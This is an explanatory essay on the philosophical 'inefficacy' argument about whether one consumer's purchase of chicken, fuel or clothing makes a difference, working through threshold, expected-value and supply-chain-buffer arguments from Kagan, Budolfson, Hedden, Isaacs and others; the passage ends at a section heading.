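# Does one person's choice matter? Ethical reasoning about small, spread-out and unseen effects of consumption

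## What is the argument that one person's choice makes no difference?

In what philosophers call *collective harm cases*, many similar acts together cause harm, but no single act seems to make a difference. The usual examples are factory farming, climate change and sweatshop labor, where the harm comes from millions of similar purchases and buyers almost never see the animals, places or workers affected. The *inefficacy argument* is that one person's choice will not change the outcome, so the outcome gives that person no reason to choose differently. It is also called the causal impotence argument or the "drop in the ocean" argument.

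Take a chicken at the supermarket. The philosopher Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, supposes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more in its life than a shopper gains by eating it instead of something vegetarian. That sounds like a case against buying it. But this chicken is already dead, and the butcher is not counting closely enough for one sale to alter the next order. For a sense of scale, Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, notes that the American meat company Tyson produced an average of 40.9 million chickens a week in its 2013 fiscal year. So the shopper may reason as follows:

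1. Whether I buy this chicken will not change how many chickens farms raise, or how they treat them.
2. If it will not change those things, my buying it adds nothing to the suffering of chickens.
3. The suffering of chickens gives me a reason not to buy only if my buying adds to it.
4. So the suffering of chickens gives me no reason not to buy this chicken.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is stronger than it may look. A shopper who said "there is some reason not to buy, but dinner matters more" would be weighing one reason against another, but this argument leaves no such reason to weigh. The third premise has common-sense support because, as Nefsky (2023) explains in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, holding back looks superfluous to the goal if things will go the same either way.

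Even becoming a vegetarian does not obviously make a difference. Nefsky imagines someone who would otherwise buy four chickens a month for sixty years, or 2,880 in total. A farm that reviews its sales every month would face a shortfall of four chickens at each review, rather than 2,880 at once.

The argument does not challenge reasons unrelated to what happens on farms, such as a belief that eating animals is wrong in itself. It also does not depend on doubting that a mass change in buying would do good. That is a separate doubt, which is sometimes fair. People disagree, for instance, about whether fair trade certification reduces poverty among coffee farmers. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes people who switch between the two doubts when they talk about voting. They first say that one vote cannot matter and, when challenged, say instead that nobody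 knows which candidate is better. But uncertainty about the candidates would be just as much of a problem for a voter who was sure to decide the election.

The argument is a puzzle, and more than a convenient excuse, because many people who can't find a flaw in it still reject its conclusion. Nefsky describes the conflict in three claims. If enough people made different food choices, they would prevent or reduce grave harms. That alone should give each of them a good moral reason to make those choices. Yet any one person's choice seems to make no difference.

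Some cases make the second claim hard to resist. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, imagines a Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor swimming pool, drives a gas-guzzling SUV to a grocery store down the street, and takes it out on Sundays for fun. Living like this seems clearly wrong, given what everyone knows about the climate, yet it is hard to name a single drive that made a drought worse. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, traces the discomfort to two intuitions that most people hold at once: that they ought to join collective efforts to make things better, and that whether they ought to do something depends heavily on the difference it would make.

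### Marginal, average and expected effect

"Making a difference" can refer to three different quantities. Some invented numbers for one town will show how far apart they can be.

The *average effect* is the total effect of all the acts divided by the number of acts. Suppose the town's shoppers buy 10,000 chickens in a week, and farms raise 11,000 to supply them because some spoil on the shelf. The average effect of a purchase is then 1.1 chickens raised.

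The *marginal effect* is the difference one additional act makes, given what everyone else does. Suppose a shopper buys lentils instead of a chicken, the store throws out one more chicken that night, and the farms raise as many chickens as before. Buying the chicken would have had a marginal effect of zero on the number raised.

The *expected effect* of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. The shopper cannot see the store's order book. Suppose there is a 1-in-500 chance that one more sale leads farms to raise 300 more chickens, and that the sale otherwise has no effect. The expected effect is 300 ÷ 500, or 0.6 of a chicken.

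All three figures describe the same purchase. A shopper who says "this almost certainly changes nothing" may be right about the marginal effect but has said very little about the expected one. Philosophers disagree about how close the expected effect of a real purchase comes to the average, which depends on how supply chains work. Kagan thinks an occasional sale triggers a large order, which keeps the expected effect substantial, while Nefsky thinks slack in the system can reduce it to almost nothing.

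### Whose problem is it?

The argument is most awkward for *act consequentialism*, the view that an act is right if no alternative has better consequences, or better expected consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism more broadly, so that whether an act is right may depend on the consequences of the act itself or of something related to it, such as a motive or a general rule. Act consequentialists consider only the consequences of the act itself, so they have no grounds to condemn an act that changes nothing.

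Kagan illustrates this with two polluters. One factory owner releases poison into a stream, and a girl in the village below drinks the water and dies. She would have lived if the owner had acted differently, so the act was wrong. The other owner sends toxins up a smokestack so tall that the wind scatters them across the country, and nobody breathes in more than one molecule from that plant. Tens of thousands of other plants do the same, and many people fall ill. Each owner can apparently say truthfully that their own plant made no one sick.

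Critics of consequentialism usually complain that it permits harming one person for the greater good. A consequentialist can shrug at that, since in those cases the outcome really is the best available. There is no shrugging here. The outcome is bad, people's acts produced it, and still the theory seems unable to fault any of them, so that it appears "to fail even by its own lights." (Kagan goes on to argue that the appearance is misleading.)

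Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that this argument is a problem for other moral theories as well as consequentialism. If a contribution would make no difference, someone who asks "What if everyone did that?" instead of looking at consequences can happily will that nobody makes contributions they know to be useless. An appeal to fairness has a similar problem. A free-rider profits at other people's expense, but if holding back leaves nobody worse off, it is hard to say at whose expense.

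Deontologists hold that duties and rights can make an act wrong independently of its results. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson assumes, for the sake of argument, that one purchase has no expected effect on production, and asks which duty the shopper has broken. The farmer is the one mistreating the animals, so the ordinary duty not to harm others does not clearly apply. There is usually no successful boycott for the shopper to free-ride on. The shopper should not be enriching wrongdoers either, because a purchase that doesn't affect the farm's orders should not affect its profits. That leaves complicity, meaning moral involvement in a wrong that others mainly do. Budolfson objects that a simple ban on complicity would rule out nearly all shopping, because nearly everything in the shops depends on oil companies that commit serious abuses.

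The point about profit is clever, but it holds only if the assumption behind it does. If a purchase has a small chance of changing an order, it has the same small chance of paying the farmer. Even so, people who reject consequentialism have to explain what the shopper does wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveyed candidate principles about greenhouse gas emissions and concluded that no defensible one shows that individuals are obliged to cut theirs.

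### What "negligible" can mean

Few people who use the argument would insist, if pressed, that their effect is exactly zero. They would say it is negligible. In *Collective Action & Climate Change*, Chellappah writes out the emissions version with "zero expected effects" in the premises and then with "small expected effects." The change matters more than it seems to, because it is close to a truism that an act with no effect does no harm, while the claim that an act with a small effect does no harm is substantive and needs its own defense. The kind of defense it needs depends on what "negligible" means.

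The claim that one person's choice makes no difference can mean that it has a tiny chance of a large effect. Parfit cites an estimate that a voter in one of the large, closely fought American states has about one chance in a hundred million of changing who becomes president. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), another post on the same blog, calls treating such a chance as zero the "rounding to zero" fallacy.

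"Making no difference" can also mean having an effect that is certain but tiny. In another of Kagan's examples, factories release particles that do not damage health but together make the sky gloomy and gray. Each factory adds at most one particle to anyone's field of view. That particle is definitely there, so calculating probabilities will not show whether it makes anybody's day any worse.

An unseen effect can also be one that nobody can observe or trace. Parfit's example is a dose of radiation that causes a fatal cancer many years later. The harm is enormous and the victim notices it, but nobody can connect it to the person who gave the dose. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, asks on what grounds philosophers who deny that individuals cause climate harm can claim to know that. The question is fair, because nobody could pick out the effect of one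 car trip on the weather even if it were large, so failing to find an effect is poor evidence that none exists.

These claims need separate arguments. Parfit allows that it is plausible to call an imperceptible benefit no benefit, but not to call a very small chance no chance. A single purchase can also be negligible in more than one way. If a chicken sale does trigger a larger order, the effect is large but was unlikely, and no one will ever find out which sale caused it.

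### A small share and a small amount

Another confusion is purely arithmetical. Suppose 10 million buyers together cause 10 million animal-years of suffering. Each buyer's share of the total is only 0.00001%, which sounds negligible, but the average effect is one animal-year per buyer, which is easier to take seriously. The percentage mostly reflects how many other people are involved. If there were ten times as many buyers and ten times as much suffering, each buyer's share would fall to a tenth, but the average would still be one animal-year.

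People sometimes conclude that their impact is small because it is small compared with a very big problem. Venkatesh lists this among the plain errors of reasoning that lead people to overlook what they do. Global poverty is huge, but helping one poor child get an education could still have a big effect on that child's life. One American's emissions are a minute fraction of the world's, but Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, estimates very tentatively that they shorten people's lives by a total of about half a year across the whole population if the world responds moderately strongly to climate change, and by six or seven years if it responds very weakly.

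The opposite mistake is to treat the average effect per person as the effect one person can have. In an example from Parfit, a hundred trapped miners can be brought up in a lift if four people stand on a platform. Four people are ready to do it. A fifth could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If each rescuer gets credit for an equal share of the result, joining counts as saving twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the miners will live either way, and if the fifth person joins, the other ten people will die. Similarly, in the example of the 10 million buyers, the average of one animal-year per buyer is a good answer to anyone who says that 0.00001% is too little to care about, but it does not show that a buyer who stops will spare an animal a year of suffering. That depends on the marginal effect or, for someone who has to decide without knowing it, the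 expected effect.

### Meat, carbon and clothing

These descriptions fit different standard examples. Buying meat looks most like a tiny chance of a large effect. Kagan thinks most chicken purchases do nothing, but occasionally one triggers a bigger order.

Burning a gallon of gasoline certainly adds carbon dioxide to the air, but whether the addition harms anyone is disputed. Broome (2019) argues in *Against Denialism* that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. According to Nefsky, part of Broome's case concerns discrete events such as typhoons, where an extra emission has some chance of determining whether one occurs, and part concerns continuous processes such as sinking water tables, which each emission would make very slightly worse. Nefsky rejects the argument from continuous processes, arguing that one more drive might raise the sea by a trillionth of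 a meter without making the rise any more harmful. Whoever is right, nobody will be able to trace any harm back to the driver.

Sweatshop goods often raise a different problem, which Venkatesh calls pre-emption. If one person does not do something, someone else will do something equivalent. A clothing manufacturer that improved conditions for its workers would lose business to a harsher rival, as would a multinational that paid its manufacturers more. Appealing to expected effects does not solve this problem, because if the replacement is certain, even a large act has no chance of changing the outcome.

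Strictly speaking, that point is about companies. A shopper who doesn't buy a T-shirt may have a small chance of reducing an order, much as with the chicken. But the wrong is how the factory treats its workers, and a smaller order does not by itself improve that. Pre-emption can also apply to carbon emissions. Where firms must buy permits to emit and the number of permits is fixed, other firms use the permits freed up by one person's restraint and emit instead. Venkatesh expects this to reduce the effect of cutting back but not eliminate it, since not all emissions require permits.

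## Can a purchase matter if most purchases change nothing?

Kagan and several other consequentialists have answered the inefficacy argument by pointing out that an occasional sale triggers a large order. This reply depends on *thresholds*, levels of total demand at which the outcome changes all at once.

### One chance in twenty-five

Kagan imagines a butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25. The butcher doesn't care whether 7, 13 or 23 have sold, but orders another crate after the 25th sale, and a farm then raises 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many have sold has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering that order. The expected effect of the purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one more bird raised, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale.

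The expected effect doesn't depend on the size of the crate, so much bigger jumps give the same result. Singer (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, treated a certainty of saving ten chickens a year as equal to a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving 100,000. In 2004 the philosopher Alastair Norcross supposed that 250 million Americans each eat 25 chickens a year, and that the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 of them give up chicken. Each group of 10,000 then spares 250,000 birds a year. One person who quits has a 1-in-10,000 chance of sparing those 250,000, so the expected number spared is 25, the same number that person used to eat. Norcross had no idea whether 10,000 was the right figure and thought it unimportant.

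A longer supply chain does not change the expected effect of one purchase either. Kagan admits that a real butcher calls a supplier, who calls the farm only after enough grocers have ordered, and that the farm may add a thousand birds at a time. If the supplier waits for 40 crates, the shopper has a 1/25 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,000, chance of causing the farm to raise 1,000 more birds.

Kagan shows that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on whether the buyer was the 25th customer. Suppose 67 people each buy a chicken today. The butcher orders two crates of 25, and would have ordered two if any one of the 67 had stayed at home. That includes the customer who bought the fiftieth chicken, because the next person in line would have bought it instead. A buyer is *pivotal* if the outcome would have been different without that person's purchase, so none of the 67 was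 pivotal. If exactly 50 people buy, all 50 are pivotal, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any one of them had stayed at home. With no special information, a shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of being part of a total that is a multiple of 25, and so of adding a crate of 25 birds to the order. The expected effect is again one bird.

Kagan also generalizes the reasoning. Suppose n people act, their acts together do harm B and produce benefits g, and each person has a 1/n chance of triggering the whole harm. Each act then has an expected value of g/n − B/n, which is negative whenever the practice as a whole does more harm than good (B > g).

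Instead of counting to 25, a real butcher may glance at the shelf and reorder when it looks a bit empty. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* discusses this kind of worry as the "fluctuation fallacy". The trigger may depend on luck and mood, and perhaps nobody can find out what it was, but on any given day some number of sales would still have prompted the order.

The blog post *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) states the threshold argument in one line, 1/N × N = one chicken death, with the condition "all else equal". Most of the later dispute is about whether that condition holds.

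### Richard's T-shirts

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, quotes the passages from Singer, Norcross and Kagan and argues that they share a mistake. Budolfson's counterexample is a man called Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. The shirts cost almost nothing to make, so he prints far more than he needs and sells the leftovers to a neighbor, who burns them in a stove. For many years Richard has printed 20,000 shirts a month and sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 for the next.

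Crossing the threshold here adds 5,000 shirts, but a customer triggers that jump only if everyone else buys exactly 18,000 shirts that month, and sales have never come near that number. The reasoning about crates doesn't fit this case, because it would give each customer a 1-in-5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts, for an expected effect of one shirt.

Some invented probabilities show how far off the 1-in-5,000 figure is. A generous assumption for the threshold argument is a 1-in-1,000 chance that this month's sales fall between 17,000 and 19,000, with every total in that range equally likely. The chance of hitting exactly 18,000 is then about 1/1,000 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 2 million. Multiplying by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of 0.0025 of a shirt. If monthly sales instead follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the expected effect is less than a ten-millionth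 of a shirt.

The 1-in-5,000 figure would be right for someone who thought sales were equally likely to land anywhere in a 5,000-shirt range containing one threshold. Richard's customers know that some sales totals are more likely than others. Budolfson concludes that "my purchase has an expected effect of E/n" does not follow from "n more purchases would have effect E" and "I don't know how many other people will buy". The inference also requires that the shopper have no other relevant evidence, which Budolfson thinks is nearly always false.

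This is a good objection to the threshold argument as Kagan states it, because he claims a shopper can know the result without knowing anything about the particular shop. Whether it also defends the inefficacy argument depends on how closely real shops resemble Richard's basement. Budolfson thinks they resemble it closely. Supply chains contain *buffers*, which are slack such as spare stock or waste that may absorb a small change in demand. For instance, supermarkets and wholesalers let some meat go out of date and sell it for dog food. These buffers may be much smaller than Richard's, but Budolfson thinks they matter because they are reliably there at every stage.

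Chignell (2020), in *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory*, builds a similar case around a fast-food company that orders 1,000,000 chickens a month and makes about 20 sandwiches from each. While monthly sales stay between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, the managers don't change the order, and they throw out or donate the surplus. If sales fall below 19.9 million, they cut the next order by 5,000 birds, and they have similar thresholds at every 100,000 sandwiches below that. By the threshold argument, each sandwich has an expected effect of 1/100,000 × 5,000, or 1/20 of a bird, which is the amount of chicken in it. But sales have stayed in that top range every month for ten years, so a customer who skips a sandwich will almost certainly just add a patty to the surplus. Chignell expects the company's supplier, the farmer and the hatchery to have similar buffers.

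Even this example is less extreme than it looks. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, calculate that 20 of these sandwiches have an expected effect of more than 0.08 of a bird. That is about a twelfth of what the threshold argument predicts, but still well above zero, presumably because ten years is only 120 months, which is too short a record to rule out an unusual month. If a chicken's suffering is more than 12 times as bad as 20 sandwiches are good, buying the sandwiches still does more expected harm than good. Isaacs and colleagues suggest imagining a hundred years of unchanged orders for a stronger example.

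### What a real shopper knows

Hedden points out in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers help determine where thresholds are, typically by pushing them further apart, but don't eliminate them. If a buffer means that a store changes its order after every 1,000 sales instead of every 25, a shopper is less likely to trigger a change, but the change is bigger. Kagan had already acknowledged that thresholds might be widely spaced.

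Richard's customers escape this because they know where the threshold is and roughly how many shirts other people will buy, so they know they are thousands of sales away from making a difference. Hedden thinks we should expect the same of well-informed people in general. Most purchases do nothing, so someone who learned everything about the supply chain would nearly always learn that their own purchase does nothing. The exception is the rare person who learns that sales are right at the threshold, for whom the expected effect rises sharply.

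Supermarket shoppers, by contrast, know that buffers and trends in demand exist, but not where the thresholds fall once the buffers are taken into account, or how close this week's sales are to one. Hedden admits to having not even a rough idea of how many chickens the world eats in a year, and doubts that industry experts could locate the thresholds that matter in the long run.

Chignell thinks such ignorance is beside the point, since a customer needs to know only that the chance of standing on a threshold is extremely small. That is not enough. Everybody in this debate agrees that the chance is extremely small. What they disagree about is whether it is small compared with the size of the jump, and a 1-in-a-million chance of sparing a million birds is extremely small too. (Whether people may ignore chances like that altogether is a separate question.)

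Budolfson compares shoppers with voters who know that one candidate has a solid lead. Hedden replies that voters can learn from polls roughly how far they are from the threshold, but shoppers have nothing like polls.

Budolfson also argues that even if a purchase somehow raised the price of cattle by a cent, the size of the herd would hardly change, because ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford and accept whatever price they get. Hedden answers that this holds at most in the short run. Lower profits this year leave ranchers with less to spend next year and may lead a few to give up cattle or switch to sheep.

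### Adding up a million purchases

Hedden's reply leaves the size of the effect open. Isaacs and colleagues try to set a minimum for it, starting from what economists know about large changes in demand. *Cumulative elasticity* is how many units production changes for each one-unit change in demand, after prices have adjusted. Isaacs and colleagues use a published estimate of 0.76 for chicken. So if Americans bought a million more chickens in a week, scattered across the country, farms would raise about 760,000 more.

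If we add those million purchases one at a time and write down how much each adds to expected production, the entries must add up to 760,000 birds, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The entries average 0.76, so they can't all be smaller than that. If each purchase added only a thousandth of a bird, the total would be just 1,000.

Let E(k) be the expected number of additional birds when people buy k additional chickens. The kth purchase then contributes d(k) = E(k) − E(k − 1). The sum of d(1) through d(N) is E(N), because the other terms cancel. If the first purchase is at least a fraction c as effective as each of the others, its expected effect is at least c × E(N)/N. For example, if c is one half, the expected effect is at least 0.38 of a bird.

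This arithmetic refutes the claim that large changes in demand have expected effects but no single purchase does. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* calls that claim the "chunky fallacy", since enough small changes make up a large one. But a skeptic can accept the arithmetic and still insist that today's purchase is one of those with little expected effect. In Chignell's company, when sales are in the middle of the band, buying one more sandwich has almost no expected effect, while a sandwich bought after 50,000 unexpected extra sales might well trigger a bigger order.

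So Isaacs and colleagues need a premise they call Parity, which is that the purchase a shopper is considering is not dramatically less effective than it would be if up to a million more chickens were sold elsewhere. They defend it by arguing that a million chickens is not very many. Spread over the country's supermarkets, it comes to fewer than three more sales per store that week, and an average store sells the meat of over a thousand chickens a week. If Parity fails, then either three more sales at the local store dramatically change the effect of the next one, or the effect of buying a chicken there depends heavily on what happens at thousands of distant stores. They find both ideas strange.

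The idea about faraway stores is less strange than Isaacs and colleagues suggest. Chignell's company adds up sales from all its restaurants before it places an order, so the effect of buying a sandwich in one town depends on sales in the others. Isaacs and colleagues answer that the real market is more like a million independent retailers than one giant company. That seems right for chicken as a whole, but it's a judgment about how the industry is organized, and someone who thinks a few large firms make most of the decisions will find Parity less convincing.

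The sum does count against another of Budolfson's examples. Budolfson argues that switching off the lights at home lowers the neighborhood's voltage by too little for power companies to detect, so the expected effect on the electricity they generate is essentially zero. But if a million households switching off their lights would reduce generation, the changes made by each successive household must add up to that reduction, and it is hard to see why this household's change should be so much smaller than the rest.

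### Not knowing the total

Isaacs and colleagues give another argument that doesn't rely on Parity. Nobody knows exactly how many chickens other people will buy. In 2022 a well-informed shopper could be confident that Americans would eat between 9 and 10 billion that year, but not that the figure would be 9.601 billion rather than 9.602 billion. Suppose, for simplicity, that every total in that range is equally likely.

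Buying a chicken raises the total number bought that year from n to n + 1, where n could be any number from 9 billion to 10 billion. The expected effect on production is the average effect of these billion possible steps. Together the steps make up the whole increase from 9 to 10 billion, so their average effect is the difference in production between a year when people buy 10 billion chickens and a year when they buy 9 billion, divided by a billion.

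The expected effect of a purchase doesn't depend on how unevenly production rises with demand. In an extreme case, farms would ignore demand until it reached 9.37 billion birds and then raise 760 million more all at once. For a shopper who doesn't know the current total, the chance that a particular purchase brings it to exactly 9.37 billion is one in a billion, so the expected increase is a billionth of 760 million, or 0.76 birds.

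Real uncertainty isn't flat like this, so Isaacs and colleagues prove a result for any distribution that is spread out enough. They illustrate it with a bell curve that peaks at 9.6 billion chickens and has a standard deviation of 10 million. A shopper with these beliefs is about 95% confident that the year's total will fall between 9.58 and 9.62 billion, which is already remarkably well informed. They look at blocks of a million purchases, and the result is a lower limit on the expected effect of one:

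0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 of a chicken

- 0.76 is the average effect per purchase when people buy a million more chickens.
- 0.04 is what they call the *tightness* of the distribution. For a curve with one peak, it is the probability that the total lands in the likeliest stretch one million wide. A million is a tenth of the standard deviation here, and a stretch of that width around the peak has a probability of about 4%.
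- 2 is a cap on how badly behaved production can be. The assumption is that a million more purchases never lead to more than two million more birds, whatever the starting total.

The subtraction works as follows. If all the totals within a stretch of a million were equally likely, the jumps inside it would average out perfectly, as they did with the flat distribution. They are not quite equally likely, so Isaacs and colleagues count only the probability that they have in common, which is the probability of the least likely total in the stretch. For that part the averaging is exact. The leftover unevenness comes to 4% of the probability overall, and the proof makes the worst assumption about it, namely that purchases there contribute nothing to the average. Given the cap, this costs at most 2 × 0.04, or 0.08 of a bird per purchase. (The proof also assumes that buying more chickens never lowers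 expected production.)

The same formula shows how much a shopper would have to know before the guarantee disappeared. The first row below is the calculation by Isaacs and colleagues. The other rows use different figures in their formula but keep the 0.76 and the cap of 2.

| Block of purchases | Standard deviation of the total | Tightness | Lower limit per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million | 0.04 | 0.68 |
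| 1 million | 2 million | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 50 million | 250 million | 0.08 | 0.60 |

In the third row, the shopper can predict the nation's chicken consumption to within about one part in 10,000. The formula then guarantees no effect, but that doesn't prove the effect is zero. The last row addresses an objection to the original figures, that economists may never have measured the response to a shift as small as a million birds, which is only about 0.01% of a year's consumption. It is more believable that they have measured the response to a shift of 50 million, or about half a percent. A standard deviation of 250 million fits a shopper who knows only that the total will be between 9 and 10 billion, and the limit for that shopper is still 0.60.

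Isaacs and colleagues warn against taking 0.68 literally, since they are arguing about orders of magnitude. The figure would fall to a thousandth of a bird only if the market were much stranger or the shopper much better informed.

The proof doesn't apply to Chignell's company because the distribution is so narrow. The company changes its order only if the month's sandwiches use fewer than 995,000 chickens or more than 1,000,000. For a purchase there to have an expected effect below 0.001, a customer would have to be more than 99% sure that the total will fall between 996,000 and 999,000. Few people are that sure about the total sales of anything they buy.

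### Signals that get lost on the way

This reasoning may seem to ignore the many people between a shopper and a farm. Budolfson argues that each link in the supply chain may fail to pass on the effect of a purchase, and that multiplying the chances at each link leaves only a very small chance that the effect reaches the farm.

Isaacs and colleagues answer by imagining a deliberately unrealistic supply chain in which retailers send changes in their orders to the wholesaler by carrier pigeon, and one pigeon in ten arrives. The wholesaler passes them on to the farm by skywriting, which also works one time in ten, so only 1% of signals get through. A purchase that would otherwise have led to one more bird therefore has an expected effect of 0.01 birds. A million such purchases have an expected effect of 10,000 birds instead of a million, which is the same proportional reduction. At least one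 signal is far more likely to arrive when a million are sent, but the expected share that arrives is the same. If real supply chains lost nearly all signals, economists would find that production hardly responds even to large changes in demand, but they find a response of about 0.76.

This deals with signals that are lost at random. If a buffer absorbs small changes but passes on large ones, the argument has to rely instead on Parity or on the shopper's uncertainty.

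Waste alone doesn't create that kind of buffer. Isaacs and colleagues compare two grocery stores that review their sales every month. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell. ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than it expects to sell, and the surplus becomes rotisserie chicken, dog food or garbage. But if either store's expected sales fall by ten, its order falls by ten. Richard's customers make no difference because he prints 20,000 shirts even if sales vary widely within a certain range. A store can have just as much surplus and still adjust its orders closely to sales, so a dumpster full of chicken behind the supermarket is weak evidence that buying less does nothing.

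### When the replies fail

Arguments from expected effects fail when a buyer knows that a purchase won't change the butcher's order. Kagan imagines a phone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove that the local butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. One more purchase makes 67, and the butcher orders two crates either way. The expected effect of buying is zero, so Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no complaint about the purchase itself, although it might still encourage other people to eat chicken.

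Isaacs and colleagues give a more ordinary example, an employee who knows the store's ordering policy and monthly sales. The employee might correctly conclude that buying chicken there is especially unlikely to matter. But purchases can't all be less likely than average to matter. Sometimes the employee will instead see that the next sale will trigger an order for a crate of 25, which makes buying that chicken 25 times worse than it looks to an ordinary customer.

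The replies also fail if large changes in demand have no effect. If a government bought surplus chickens and destroyed them to keep prices high, production might no longer depend on consumption, and even a million purchases could have no effect. As Venkatesh argues, the replies also don't solve the problem of pre-emption.

A subtler failure comes from dependence between demand and the producer's policy. The uncertainty argument assumes that how many chickens people actually buy is no clue to how production *would* respond to different numbers. Isaacs and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a story they call Newcomb's Chicken. A highly reliable predictor studies a person's social media history and produces two chickens if it predicts a purchase and one if it doesn't. Chickens and purchases go together almost perfectly, yet by the time the shopper decides, the predictor has already produced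 the chickens, and the decision itself changes nothing. (Some philosophers think that correlations of this kind can matter morally, but the expected-value reply does not rely on that view.)

In a more businesslike version of Hedden's case, Richard always sets his threshold well above the sales he expects. A customer knows this but has no idea whether he sells 15,000 shirts a month or 150,000. Because the threshold moves with sales, not knowing the total no longer makes the customer less sure that sales will fall short of it. Hedden doubts that the chicken market works like this, since it has many independent producers whose numbers fluctuate, and none of them controls world production or cares much about exact world demand.

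One might add that if a producer keeps adjusting thresholds to expected sales, and bases those expectations on past sales, then today's purchase slightly changes the next forecast, so its effect is delayed rather than eliminated. The predictor in Newcomb's Chicken avoids this only because it bases its predictions on social media.

Hedden also describes a case that no appeal to probability can handle. Infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip theirs, everyone spends eternity in heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. One switch can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person's chance of making a difference is exactly zero. The expected-value reply therefore doesn't cover every collective harm, but Hedden is willing to give up the infinite cases, where people have no settled opinion about what is wrong anyway.

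### Buffers that defeat a whole group

Even if a buffer does make each person's expected effect negligible, consequentialism is not obviously in trouble. The original problem was that everybody could follow the theory correctly and together produce a result that is bad by the theory's own standard. But a buffer strong enough to absorb the effect of one person's restraint may also be strong enough to absorb the effect of a large group's. If so, the theory correctly implies that the group members' restraint won't help.

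In a month when Chignell's company would otherwise sell 19.95 million sandwiches, sales must fall by more than 50,000 before the managers order fewer chickens. If only 10,000 customers would ever give up their sandwiches for moral reasons, they achieve nothing, separately or together. That is sad, but the fault lies with the company and the other customers. If 200,000 would give them up, together they can easily cross a threshold. But anyone who takes that possibility seriously can't be as confident that sales will stay inside the usual band, because the ten-year record comes from a time when those people were still buying. Each person's chance of being pivotal is then no longer negligible.

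This weakens the buffer examples considerably, but not completely. The 200,000 might all expect one another to keep buying. Each would then be right that buying one fewer sandwich will make no difference, but together they would miss a result they could have achieved. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* accepts that everyone can act rightly, judged by actual results, and still bring about something bad. It treats this as a reason to expect less of moral theories rather than as an objection to consequentialism. The 200,000 lack a way to coordinate, and that problem would remain even if the company's supply chain had no waste.

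### How large does the effect have to be?

For chickens, the exact size of a purchase's expected effect may not matter much. Isaacs and colleagues note that a chicken typically spends 40 days on a factory farm. If buying one had an expected effect of only 0.25 of a bird, that would be like causing one bird to spend 10 days there for certain, and they don't think this would change the verdict. For Hedden, an expected effect of even 0.01 is enough if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure that people get from eating 100 chickens instead of vegetarian meals.

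Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, object that such verdicts depend on details that nobody has worked out. They adapt Norcross's thought experiment about a chocolate mousse whose special ingredient comes from tortured puppies. One restaurant tortures a puppy for every 10 orders, and a rival tortures one for every 100,000. At the first restaurant, a customer should refuse the mousse if a puppy's suffering outweighs 10 times the extra pleasure of eating mousse instead of a vegan chocolate bar. At the rival, the suffering has to outweigh 100,000 times that pleasure. They compare the chance that an order at the rival causes a puppy's torture with an average American driver's chance of killing someone in the next month, a risk that few people think obliges them to stop driving.

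They are right that the threshold argument can't support a blanket rule. But the rival's mousse is an example of much less harm per dessert, not of inefficacy. Its average effect is also one puppy per 100,000 desserts, so the expected effect of an order equals the average, as Singer, Norcross and Kagan said it would. If one order from the rival is acceptable because the pleasure outweighs a 1-in-100,000 share of the harm, then by the same reasoning 100,000 orders are acceptable too.

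The harm per serving also depends on the animal. Aylsworth and Pham model a burger chain that slaughters its own cattle. A steer yields about 570 pounds of usable beef, enough for 4,560 two-ounce burgers, so ignoring waste, each burger has a 1-in-4,560 chance of requiring another steer. A man who eats one every Friday for thirty years eats 1,560 burgers, which gives him about a 29% chance of requiring another steer, so Aylsworth and Pham go too far when they say he is highly unlikely ever to make a difference to a single animal. A chicken feeds only two or three people, so giving up a weekly chicken sandwich would spare a bird about every other week.

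Aylsworth and Pham note with some disbelief that a consequentialist who takes these expected-value calculations seriously should strongly prefer people to eat at a burger chain rather than a chicken chain. They treat this as a sign of how arbitrary expected value can be, but the obvious reason for the preference is that supplying a given number of meals takes far more chickens than cattle.

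## How far does production fall when one person stops buying?

The figure of 0.76 that Isaacs and colleagues use for chicken is below 1 because prices adjust. When someone stops buying chicken, sellers have slightly more than they can sell at the old price, so the price dips. Some other people then buy a little more chicken than they otherwise would, and farms, which earn a little less per bird, raise fewer. For each chicken the first person gives up, production falls by less than one.

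Rose (2019), in *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?*, describes a friend who took this reasoning further. Soon after Rose became a vegetarian, the friend objected that meat would get cheaper, other people would eat more of it, and total consumption would stay the same. The friend was right that the price would fall and other people would eat more. But whether they offset all of Rose's reduction or only a quarter of it depends on how strongly producers and buyers respond to price.

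### The share that remains

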